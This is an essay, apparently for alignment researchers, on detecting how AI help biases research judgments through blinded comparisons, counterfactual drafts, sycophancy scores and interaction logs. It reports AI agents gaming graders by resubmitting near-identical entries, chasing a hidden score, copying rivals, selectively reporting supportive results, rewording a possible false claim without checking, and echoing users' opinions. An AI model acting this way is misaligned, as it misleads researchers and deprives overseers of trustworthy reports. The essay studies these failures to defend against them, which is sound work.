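Suppose the AI's account wins in 15 of the 20 pairs. If authorship made no difference, each vote would be like a fair coin toss. Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and 21,700 of these, or 2.1%, have at least 15 heads. Because 15 or more wins for the human accounts would have been just as surprising, the two-sided probability is double that, about 4%. For 14 wins out of 20, it would be about 12%.

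A test with 20 pairs will miss a moderate effect most of the time. If raters would favour the AI's account in 65% of all such pairs, it has only about a one in four chance of winning 15 or more of 20, so a 12–8 result is not much reassurance. Asking more colleagues to read the same pairs makes the vote on each pair more reliable, but the sample is still 20 pairs. If one colleague wrote all the human accounts, the test compares the agent only with that colleague.

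The shared template removes differences in layout but leaves the wording alone, since confident wording is part of what she wants to measure. She shouldn't have a language model rewrite both accounts in a neutral style. When Röttger and colleagues had models rewrite people's own finished paragraphs, readers' ratings still changed by about 5 points on average. If she has time for a second round, a person could reduce each account to a list of facts and caveats. If the AI's advantage then disappears, the wording probably caused it; if not, the agent's choice of facts is the more likely cause.

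The guesses show whether the blinding worked. Raters who can't tell the difference will be right about 10 times in 20. If they are right 16 times, some of their votes may reflect what they think of AI in general. Clinical researchers run the same check. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a trial in which assessors' guesses about who had received the treatment were significantly related to the truth, possibly because participants had accidentally revealed it. But a correct guess may also mean that the rater preferred one account and assumed the better one came from the AI, which is why step 5 asks for reasons.

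### Which version is right?

A score of 15 out of 20 shows that the agent's accounts make the model look more honest than the colleague's do, but not which accounts are right. The agent may have noticed reassuring details that the colleague missed, or it may have left out her doubts.

People's preferences are a poor guide here. In two further experiments, Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers with more money and shifted their own opinions further towards those writers' views. The effect was strongest where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer. Where it had changed those impressions little, the AI's text was no more persuasive than the person's own.

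To find out which accounts are more accurate, someone needs to check them against the system's records, again without knowing who wrote them. If the AI's account is more accurate in five of the 15 pairs it won, the colleague's in six, and the two are equally accurate in four, the raters were responding to something other than accuracy. If the AI's account is more accurate in 13 of the 15, the raters had a good reason for their choice.

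The team could also plant known answers, as blinded audits do. Someone collects 60 transcripts in which the model is known to have lied and mixes them with honest ones. The agent writes up half of each kind and a colleague writes up the other half, neither knowing which transcripts contain lies. Readers who see only the write-ups then decide which transcripts need investigating. If they catch 24 of the 30 lies in the colleague's half but only 15 of the 30 in the agent's, the agent's write-ups are making lies harder to find, however much people like them. False alarms matter too, because readers would catch every lie if the write-ups made every transcript sound suspicious.

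This works only for questions that somebody can settle, such as whether the model opened a file.

### When blinding fails

Röttger and colleagues note that readers generally struggle to tell AI text from human text unless they are told. Researchers who read the same model's reports every day will probably find it easier. The content of an account can also reveal that an AI wrote it, for example by mentioning that the author read 4,000 transcripts overnight. An editor can delete that detail, but raters then lose a fair reason to trust the account.

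If a rater learns who wrote either text in a pair, the team should record this and give the pair to another rater. *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* reports a trial in which assessors learned which treatment a participant had received in 8.4% of the 16-week assessments. Assessors who were still blind scored all of these.

A team of three can't really run the full protocol, because one person writes the accounts and another edits them, which leaves only one to rate them. Two small teams could rate each other's accounts. A researcher working alone can still have a script hide which model is which.

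A blinded comparison reveals only differences between the versions, even when nobody can guess the source. If the agent chose poor tests, both accounts may be equally misleading. And if the colleague has come to read transcripts as the agent does, the votes might split 10–10 because the AI has influenced both accounts rather than neither.

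## What do counterfactual drafts reveal?

A blinded comparison requires accounts that already exist. A *counterfactual draft* is a new version of an analysis, written with one condition changed to see whether the conclusion changes too. The researcher with the 40 honesty tests could use four kinds.

| Draft | What changes | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| No-AI draft | A person works from the transcripts and system records without any AI's commentary | Did AI help change the conclusion? |
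| Opposite-view draft | The same model gets the same evidence, but the user states the opposite opinion | Does the model follow the user's view? |
| Second-model draft | Another company's model gets the same prompt | Does the conclusion depend on one model? |
| Opposing case | A person or model argues as strongly as possible for the other conclusion | Did the first draft overlook anything? |

These drafts can't replace one another. Two models might both agree with whatever the researcher tells them, so a second-model draft can miss sycophancy. A model might also ignore her opinion but have a bias of its own, which an opposite-view draft would miss.

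### Telling the model the opposite

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned the opposite-view draft into a measurement. They gave six models pairs of prompts that were identical except for the user's stance, such as "I think maybe it's A" and "I think it's not A". Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

log₁₀(share of A answers when the user leans towards A / share of A answers when the user leans away from A).

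Suppose a model calls 80% of transcripts honest when the researcher seems to think they are, and 40% when she seems to doubt it. The ratio is 2, so the score is 0.30. A score of 0 means her stance made no difference. The score is useful for fuzzy tasks because you can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

On Reddit posts about personal quarrels, the average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. The scores were higher when the models chose the better of two long answers, and generally rose as the user sounded more certain. The models had to reply with a single word, though, so they may behave differently when they write a full report.

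A draft that stays the same is not always a good sign. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often newer models changed their answers to factual questions when someone contradicted them. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. But when the other answer came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggested answers were correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting good corrections.

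The researcher should therefore add a draft with real new evidence, such as a system record showing that the model under test never opened a file it claimed to have read. If the assistant's conclusion doesn't change at all, its indifference to her opinion is much less reassuring.

She should start each draft in a new conversation. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) collected 350,000 price recommendations from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When a follow-up message asked Claude if it was sure and repeated someone else's suggested price, Claude often adopted that price and rewrote its justification as if it had worked out the new price itself. GPT-5.4 Mini was more cautious. Stating the opposite view in a follow-up message therefore partly tests how a model responds to pressure, and the model's new explanation may not show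 that the pressure mattered.

The wording of the two prompts should match as well. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when users phrased their view as a question instead of an assertion. A fair pair is "I think this model will probably be honest in use" and "I think this model probably won't be honest in use", with everything else the same.

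Adding a draft in which the researcher gives no opinion helps. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares models' answers when they are given no opinion, a correct opinion and an incorrect one. The researcher doesn't know which opinion is correct, but she can use the neutral draft to see whether the model's answer shifts equally in both directions or only towards "safe".

Finally, she needs to run each prompt several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If she runs two prompts five times each, and every probability from one is higher than every probability from the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten results can be split between the two prompts in 252 ways, five to each, and only two of these separate the high results from the low ones completely. If the prompts made no difference, she would therefore see such a split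 about 0.8% of the time (2/252).

### One dataset, many analysts

Two drafts may also differ because careful analysts often disagree. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 things about the many analysts one data set paper* (2018) reports that the teams chose 21 different combinations of control variables. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

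Brain imaging has the same problem. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. So if one colleague's no-AI draft differs from the researcher's, the difference alone is weak evidence that the AI misled her.

AI agents disagree in much the same way. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in an American stock fund. The agents made many of the same choices as human analysts, though they explored a narrower range. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus had stable preferences for particular measures.

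Five drafts from one model may agree only because of the model's tendencies, which is a good reason to make a draft with a second model. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends using models from at least two providers for data analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the red-card data. Changing the model changed how often the analyses supported the hypothesis, even among those that passed an AI audit.

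The evidence is more mixed on whether an agent's analysis follows a belief in its prompt. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short paragraph expressing a belief for or against immigration, and told them all to analyse the same survey data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration increased support for the welfare state, while the others tended to find the opposite. The gap was 72% as large as the one between human teams with opposing views.

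Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave agents an anti-immigration view and a similar task. The agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts did not shift. Differences between the two experiments might explain this. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt. Miao and colleagues also made each agent pick one result from 100, which gave its belief more chance to affect the answer. In their experiment, the gap was close to zero in the first round, grew over the next nine and grew again when the agents chose what to report. A researcher who compares only two quick first answers could miss that gap.

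Telling a model to find support for a conclusion is riskier than telling it what you believe. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared support rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code mostly reached these verdicts by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Researchers should therefore compare the drafts' findings separately from their conclusions. They should also set a rule for reaching a conclusion, such as how many false claims would count against the model, before anyone writes a draft.

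### Arguing for the opposite conclusion

Psychologists have studied a version of the opposing case since the 1980s. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

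Bhalla and Gligorić found something similar in AI models. Telling a model not to be sycophantic worked unreliably and sometimes made things worse. Having it work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought the score close to zero for most models. That method also gave the models ten worked examples and room to reason, so the improvement may not have come entirely from considering the opposite.

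Later studies with people suggest that the technique reduces anchoring but doesn't remove it. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000), a man took a ten-year-old car to 60 mechanics and dealers, suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked for their estimate. Experts who heard the higher figure valued the car at an average of 1,043 marks more than those who heard the lower one. When he asked for arguments against his figure before they gave an estimate, the gap was 347 marks.

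Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues tested a quick online version on 1,221 public-sector workers in the UK in *Designing to Debias*. Some had to give two reasons why a suggested number was too high or too low before they set a deadline for answering emails and rated an employee. This reduced the gap between the answers of people given high and low suggestions from 20 days to 14 for the deadline, and from about 19 points to 10 for the rating. The researchers asked for only two reasons because earlier research had found that asking for ten could fail, since people who struggle to think of objections may decide that the original number was right.

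Considering the opposite may do less to change how people weigh evidence. In a later preregistered test, people who used the technique judged new evidence about as one-sidedly as people who didn't. An alignment researcher needs help with both problems, since she may anchor on an agent's 85% figure and also read the transcripts too favourably.

Mussweiler and Strack point out that considering the opposite can also overcorrect, distorting a judgment that was already accurate. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that the technique may work because people split the difference between two possibilities, or because they simply feel less certain. Either could move the researcher from 85% to 70% even if 70% is no better supported.

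An AI can make this worse by writing a very good opposing case. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real link with people's attitudes, and agents with opposite beliefs still tended to reach opposite conclusions. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the study's analyses. In a sample of 40, at least two of the three human reviewers found no major error in 78%. So the existence of a convincing case against the researcher's conclusion is very weak evidence that she is wrong.

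Supplied arguments can change people's beliefs more than arguments they come up with themselves. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that giving people counter-arguments worked better than an older technique in which they wrote explanations for both possibilities before reading a claim. But the aim there was to undo false beliefs, so a larger change was an improvement. The researcher doesn't know whether her belief is false, so for her a larger change isn't necessarily better.

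She can limit the risk by writing two objections of her own before she asks an AI for more. She should then ask for the strongest case on each side, at the same length, and turn both into lists of claims she can check. If she learns that seven transcripts contain signs that the model recognised a test, she should change her estimate. A vivid paragraph on how dangerous a dishonest model could be has no bearing on whether this model is honest, so it should not affect her estimate.

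### Why one no-AI draft is weak evidence

Suppose the researcher has read the agent's report and now writes an assessment without AI. If she reaches 85% again, she can't tell whether the report made no difference or is still influencing her, because she remembers which transcripts the agent called odd and how it explained them. In Vicente and Matute's cell-image experiments, people kept making the AI's mistakes at nearly the same rate after the AI was turned off.

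AI analysts also have trouble starting over after seeing an answer. Gao and Xiao found that written peer review left the agents' disagreements almost unchanged, but showing them the five top-rated reports made their estimates converge, largely because the agents imitated the reports. In trial runs, some agents had found and copied each other's results, so the team had to isolate them. People may imitate less, but a second draft from a person or an AI is weak evidence if its author has read the first.

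A no-AI draft written after reading the report is more informative if it differs from the original. If she goes back to the transcripts and lowers her estimate to 70%, she has probably found something that the report led her to underrate. But she may also have lowered it to prove her independence. A draft written before reading the report avoids both the report's influence and the urge to prove independence, although she will have had less time to think.

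She could instead ask a colleague who hasn't seen the report to write a draft. But then the two drafts would differ in author as well as in AI help. The red-card study shows how much the author can matter, so one pair of drafts can't separate the two effects.

### Assigning questions at random

A team can separate them by letting chance decide who gets AI help, over many questions. METR used a similar design in a trial with software developers, in which chance decided whether they could use AI on each task. For judgments about models, it could work like this:

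1. The team writes a list of questions, such as "How likely is it that this model will make a false claim about its work in the next 200 tasks?"
2. Two researchers answer each question separately. A script decides at random which one may use AI, and does so only after the question is final.
3. Both get the same transcripts, records and time. The one without AI doesn't see any AI-written summary or grade.
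4. Each writes down a probability and reasons, and they don't discuss the question until both have finished.
5. The team compares all the answers by original assignment, even if someone broke the rules.

Suppose that over 40 questions about whether models will behave well, the average probability is 72% with AI and 64% without, and the gap between the two researchers' answers has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average gap is 20/√40, or about 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 14 points. The team could reasonably conclude that AI help makes its members more optimistic.

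It would take about 125 questions, ideally about several different models, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points.

An average can hide shifts in opposite directions. If AI help raises the answers to half the questions by 15 points and lowers the rest by 15, the average won't move. The team should group the questions before it sees the answers, for instance by whether the researcher had expected good or bad behaviour. Sycophancy would tend to raise the answers in the first group and lower those in the second.

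If four people answer each question, two with AI and two without, the team can also check whether AI makes their answers more alike. If two people without AI typically differ by 18 points and two with AI by 7, the AI is bringing their answers closer together. It might be helping them notice the same facts, or they might be repeating the same mistake. Scoring the answers to questions that resolve can help show which.

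Comparing counterfactual drafts shows only what the latest AI help adds, not how past AI use has already shaped the team's thinking. A note written before consulting the AI has the same limitation.

### Four drafts about the 40 tests

The researcher can't wait for 125 questions before judging her company's next model, but she can still make the four drafts. Suppose she told her assistant that the 40 passes looked reassuring, and it estimated an 85% chance that the model would be honest in use.

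| Draft | Conclusion | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No-AI draft by a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's report | 70% | AI help may have raised the estimate, but the colleague may also just be more cautious |
| Opposite-view draft, after she says that she doubts the model | 55% | The assistant is following her opinion |
| Second-model draft, with her original prompt | 83% | The first assistant's conclusion isn't unique to it |
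| Opposing case | "Probably not honest" | The verdict means nothing, since she asked for it, but one of its claims is new |

She had told both models that she found the results reassuring, so the 83% isn't independent support for the original 85%. When she removes her opinion from the prompt and runs each model five more times, both give about 70%. Most of the extra 15 points in the original figure apparently came from her remark.

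The new claim in the opposing case is that the model mentioned being tested in nine transcripts. She checks and finds seven real examples. None of the other drafts included this, so she lowers her estimate to 65% for now and reruns those seven tests in a more realistic setting.

If instead only the second model disagrees, she should look for the choice that made the two drafts differ. For example, one model may count misleading omissions as lies while the other counts only false statements. She then has to decide which definition fits her question. Averaging the two probabilities would hide that decision.

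If only the no-AI draft disagrees, she and her colleague should find the transcripts they interpreted differently and check them against the system's records. The AI may have misled her, or it may have found something her colleague missed. Someone else could rate the drafts without knowing who wrote which, to keep her from favouring the one she already likes.

If the no-AI, opposite-view and second-model drafts all give about 85%, and the opposing case contains no new facts, she has some reason for confidence. How confident she should be depends on what the drafts have in common.

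### Shared assumptions and cost

Four drafts can differ in wording and style while all assuming that the 40 tests measure honesty. Their agreement would then provide little evidence about the assumption most likely to be wrong. The researcher should list what every draft takes for granted, then ask for a draft that drops an important assumption. For example, she could ask what the results would show if the model had recognised every test as a test.

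A standard checklist of assumptions helps but won't be complete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues sorted their AI analysts' choices, about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit the categories, and at least one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. A colleague who doubts the whole approach may find more missing assumptions than another model would, since Gao and Xiao's agents explored fewer options than people do.

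AI drafts cost little to produce. An analysis in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Gao and Xiao's whole trial cost $1,558, while the human study it imitated took the equivalent of 27 years of work. The larger burden is the time people spend reading the drafts and checking their claims, and no-AI drafts also take time to write. It therefore makes sense to save the full set for conclusions that could affect a release or a major research decision. For routine work, an opinion-free prompt takes no extra time or money and removes one source of sycophancy from the start.

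Random assignment takes more work because two people answer every question, and it denies one of them help that may be useful. A less demanding version has one person per question and withholds AI from one question in five. This version needs about 156 questions to be as precise as an even split of 100, but only 31 of them are answered without AI, instead of 50.

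## What should be logged, and what can logs show?

Counterfactual drafts can show that AI help changed a conclusion, but not when or through which sentence. To find that out, the researcher could rely on memory or keep an *interaction log*, a stored record of prompts, outputs, edits and decisions from which someone can reconstruct the AI's part in a conclusion. Logging takes effort, so it is worth doing only if memory is unreliable for this purpose, as several experiments suggest.

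### What people misjudge and misremember

The best-known evidence is about speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

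The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), but the developers misjudged the difference AI made. They could judge that only by comparing their work with work they hadn't done. A researcher has to make the same kind of comparison when she asks whether she would have reached 85% without the agent's report.

METR (2026) ran a larger trial with newer tools and 57 developers, and did not find a slowdown. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. These figures probably understate the benefit, since 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026.

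It is less clear that people have become better at judging the effect. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial and adjusted for it, but they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

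People may also underestimate how often they use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56. One group predicted they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but another group, who did the tasks with a chatbot available, used it for 47%. People expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, which was not significantly different from zero. They accurately guessed how long they would take working alone, but expected tasks with AI to take half as long as they actually did. Using AI didn't correct the mistake, since people who had just done two tasks with it were less inclined to agree that the next ones were quicker without it.

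Those experiments compared different groups of people and mostly tested predictions about tasks that take under five minutes, so they are indirect evidence about memory. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested memory directly in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people come up with short ideas for problems such as plastic in the ocean, then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they reread the sentences and said where each idea had come from.

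| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% |
| AI | Person | 38% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as theirs. They may have been inferring who had the idea from who wrote the sentence. A researcher who reads an agent's explanation of a transcript and then writes it up herself is doing what the people in the last row did.

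Reading a persuasive text can distort people's memory of their earlier views, as learning an outcome does in hindsight bias. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, then gave them a one-sided article on the subject 7 to 11 weeks later. On a nine-point scale where 1 is the firmest version of a student's original view, students whose article contradicted them moved from 2.2 to 4.0. They recalled having started at 3.6, so they were aware of only about a quarter of the change. Some drift towards the middle was likely anyway because the study selected students with strong views. But students whose article agreed with them misremembered their earlier view by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.35 for those whose article contradicted them.

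### A minimal log

To make up for these failures of memory, a log needs at least the following:

- The question, in the exact words the researcher set out to answer.
- The note she wrote before consulting the AI.
- Every prompt and output in full, with the date, the exact model version, and any files or earlier conversations the model could draw on.
- Which passages of text and which choices in the analysis came from the AI. She should mark these at the time, especially ideas that she has reworded.
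- Her final judgment and probability.
- Her reasons for any change from the note, written the same day.

Software can capture the prompts and outputs, and some tools can also help mark what the AI wrote. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. The researcher has to write the rest of the log herself, which might take ten minutes.

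Separate logs for conversations, agents' actions and human decisions are better than a single file, where a dozen decisions would be hard to find among thousands of commands. The conversation log contains what a researcher and her AI assistant wrote to each other, so it can show that she asked a leading question. The action log contains an agent's commands, test runs and drafts, including the ones it abandoned. The decision log records what people concluded, when and why.

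The action log matters most when an agent chooses what to report. The agents that tried 100 analyses of immigration data and reported one would have looked ordinary to anyone who read only the final result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) argues that many faults in AI-run research may not be detectable from the finished paper, and recommends that developers log the whole workflow. The software that runs the agent should record its actions automatically, because if the agent writes its own log, a reviewer is relying on the account she is trying to check.

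Each message also needs a label showing who wrote it, because agents can start other agents, and the instructions they send may look like a person's. METR encountered this problem with logs from seven staff members in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A check of 100 random "human" messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. That is reassuring, though still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

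### What logs have revealed about people

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used logs to look for signs that someone was accepting an AI's errors. The study gave 77 people three tasks, with 15 minutes for each: ranking items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. GPT-4 helped them, but the researchers had instructed it to include particular errors and defend them. For example, the summary had 11 altered facts and the travel advice had 20 false details. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keypress, copy, paste and pause of more than three seconds.

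Liu and colleagues divided the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, had software group similar windows, and checked which groups came from people whose final answers contained many of the planted errors. Five patterns stood out:

| Task | People who absorbed more errors | People who absorbed fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1–3 times a minute, and sometimes edited the text |
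| Article and trip | No comparable pattern | Read the task before doing anything else |
| Ranking | Went back to the AI's answer for each item | Read the answer once, then ranked the items alone |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Made small edits at particular places |
| Ranking | Paused, typed and deleted questions, then accepted the AI's answer | No comparable pattern |

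The last pattern is the most interesting for research, though it covered only nine people. They acted on their doubts by questioning the AI. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it and "it convinced me". This could easily look like careful checking to an observer, but it fits the earlier evidence that questioning a model is a poor way to find out whether it is right.

Some of the other patterns are less informative than they seem. Someone who pastes more of a text full of planted errors will almost inevitably end up with more of those errors. The time limit may also have encouraged shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Six pastes in a minute in a researcher's log are not enough to show that she is relying on an AI too much. But if she opened the agent's report before reading any transcripts, that would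 be a good reason to look again at her conclusion.

Logs can also show how people spend their time, as the writing sessions behind *Reactive Writers* did, but the things that are easy to count may not be the ones that matter. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analyses two years of logs from programming tools, uses the number of characters typed as a stand-in for productivity and warns that such logs are complex and noisy. The number of prompts would be an equally rough measure of influence, since a person may change their mind after one reply or hold the same view after 50.

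### When researchers misread the logs

A complete log is useful only if people can understand it. In 2026, a team of alignment researchers examined three of its own automated projects and found the logs surprisingly hard to understand. In each project, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours, and could read each other's results. Together they submitted a couple of hundred pull requests, each a short report of a hypothesis and a result. Software scored each one on a test the agents couldn't see.

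In the first project, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. A close look at their work showed that one agent abandoned its own approach to copy a rival's. Another decided that the public test was uninformative and worked directly on raising its hidden score. A third submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row, hoping that random variation would give one a high score. None of this spoiled the overall result, but a researcher who knew the task well missed it and reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The steadily rising scores had seemed to confirm that report.

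In the second project, the agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they built harder tests and arrived at a useful result. But the team had trouble verifying it because the agents had come to describe their work in dense private jargon.

The third project led to the opposite mistake. The agents had to write an essay for an AI judge to grade, and they soon began resubmitting the same text to try to get a higher grade by chance. The same thing happened when the team repeated the project, and the researcher dismissed the whole run as worthless, even though it contained some real work. For example, one agent had restarted with a fresh memory and begun collecting data.

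Because of first impressions, one researcher overlooked cheating, and good work was overlooked in another reading of the logs. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a project ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. Three projects are too few to show how often this happens, but they are the most direct evidence available, because the readers were alignment researchers judging automated alignment research.

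The team found both mistakes by asking every agent the same questions at intervals, in a copy of its conversation. The questions included what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. An agent could lie in reply, and another model scored the answers, so the results alone don't prove anything. But people used them to decide where to look, and could then check the entries themselves.

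### Random samples and fixed questions

A researcher can guard against her first impression by reading a random sample of log entries. Suppose an agent's log has 200 entries and she would object to something in ten of them. If she reads 20 at random, she has about a 66% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and if she reads 50, about a 95% chance.

This works only if she would recognise a bad entry on its own. Ten near-identical submissions, for example, look suspicious only side by side. She could instead read ten random stretches of five entries, but if the ten duplicates are consecutive, she has slightly less than an even chance of seeing two of them together. A simple script that compares all 200 entries and lists the near-duplicates is better for this kind of problem.

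She should also write her questions before she opens the log. For the 40 honesty tests, she might ask:

- Did the agent run any tests that the report leaves out?
- Did it change a grade or a scoring rule after seeing a result?
- Did it check the system's records before explaining an odd transcript?
- What is the best piece of work in the log, and what is the worst?

To answer the last question, she has to look for evidence against her first impression, whether it was favorable or unfavorable. If a colleague answers the same questions using the same sample, without knowing what she thinks of the agent's work, the two can compare answers.

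### When an AI reads the log

The researcher kept the log to find out whether an AI's selection and emphasis had shaped her view. Few people will read 200 dense entries, but having an AI summarise them adds another round of selection and emphasis. If the same model writes the summary, both rounds may have the same slant.

METR's analysis of 5,305 coding logs shows how this can go wrong. GPT-4o condensed each log, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI. By this estimate, AI made the staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for.

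METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human ones. They correlated well (0.83), but GPT-5's were usually longer, which made AI look more helpful. This was partly because GPT-5 tended to count an agent as successful if the user left without complaining, which would include users who had given up. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

Anthropic has used Claude to estimate the time saved in 100,000 conversations with Claude. A model's estimates of its own usefulness may be accurate, but a reader would want to see them checked against other evidence.

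An AI can still help if the researcher uses it to find entries rather than judge them. She could ask it to list every entry in which the agent changed a grade, then read those entries in full. To find out what the AI misses, she can read 50 random entries before seeing its list. If she finds four changed grades and the AI listed only one of the four, she can't rely on its list for the other 150 entries.

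### Time, privacy and being watched

Reading logs properly takes a lot of time. To see how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. After they removed recordings with technical faults, rule-breaking or inconsistent times, 84 hours remained. Doing this for every research decision would be impractical. Storing a log takes much less effort than reading it, so a team could record routinely and read closely only when a conclusion affects a release or when two people disagree about what happened.

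Logs for safety work also contain sensitive material, such as weaknesses in an unreleased model or blunt remarks about a colleague's experiment. Anthropic used a privacy-protecting system to analyse its users' conversations and combined the results by type of task. Combined results don't help someone who needs to find the sentence that changed one researcher's mind. A reasonable compromise is for the researcher to share her decision log with the team and keep her conversation log herself, letting one agreed reviewer read it when a decision is important enough. The team should also set a date for deleting the conversation log.

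People may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Liu and colleagues decided against having participants think aloud, partly because people in pilot tests either stopped talking when unsupervised or found the task more mentally demanding when supervised. A researcher who expects her manager to read her prompts may avoid asking a basic question, or ask it in a private chat that isn't logged. She would then look more independent in the log than she was. This is a good reason to keep conversation logs away from anyone who evaluates her performance, whether or not doing so makes researchers more likely to keep logging.

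### The sentence before the change of mind

When the researcher audited her move from 60% to 85%, she had one factor of 1.2 that she couldn't explain. A log might have explained it. No ordinary log records which sentence a person is looking at, but she can write down her probability after each part of the report. Suppose she did:

| When | Her probability | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the report | 60% | Her own note |
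| After the results | 75% | The 40 passes |
| After the section on training | 78% | The fix for a known cause of lying |
| After the discussion | 82% | A sentence calling the odd transcript a formatting slip |
| Half an hour later | 85% | Her assistant's reply in a chat |

She couldn't account for the last step. Her conversation log shows that she told the assistant the results looked reassuring, and it answered with an estimate of 85%. She had forgotten the exchange and remembered the number as her own. The assistant gave a much lower figure when she expressed doubt, so she was right to drop that factor.

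The agent's action log shows that its first draft described the odd transcript as a possible false claim. The agent changed this to "formatting slip" 20 minutes later, without opening the system's records in between. She could not have learned this from the report or her own notes, and it gives her a specific reason to doubt the sentence.

The log shows the order of events, but not that one caused the next. She might have reached 82% because she had spent longer thinking about the 40 passes. To test the sentence's effect, she could give several colleagues the report, with the sentence deleted from half the copies, and compare their estimates.

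## Do researchers keep to such rules, and do the rules improve results?

In most experiments on recording a view first or considering the opposite, the experimenters made sure that participants followed the procedure. A busy researcher usually works without that supervision, so she can skip her note or write it after glancing at the agent's report. *Metascience*, the study of how research is done, shows what happens to such rules in everyday work. Preregistration is the best test case because many thousands of scientists have tried it and anyone can compare their public plans with their published papers.

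### How preregistration works

A scientist who preregisters a study puts her hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a public archive before she sees the data. The archive dates the plan and stops her from changing it. She can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results she predicted. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

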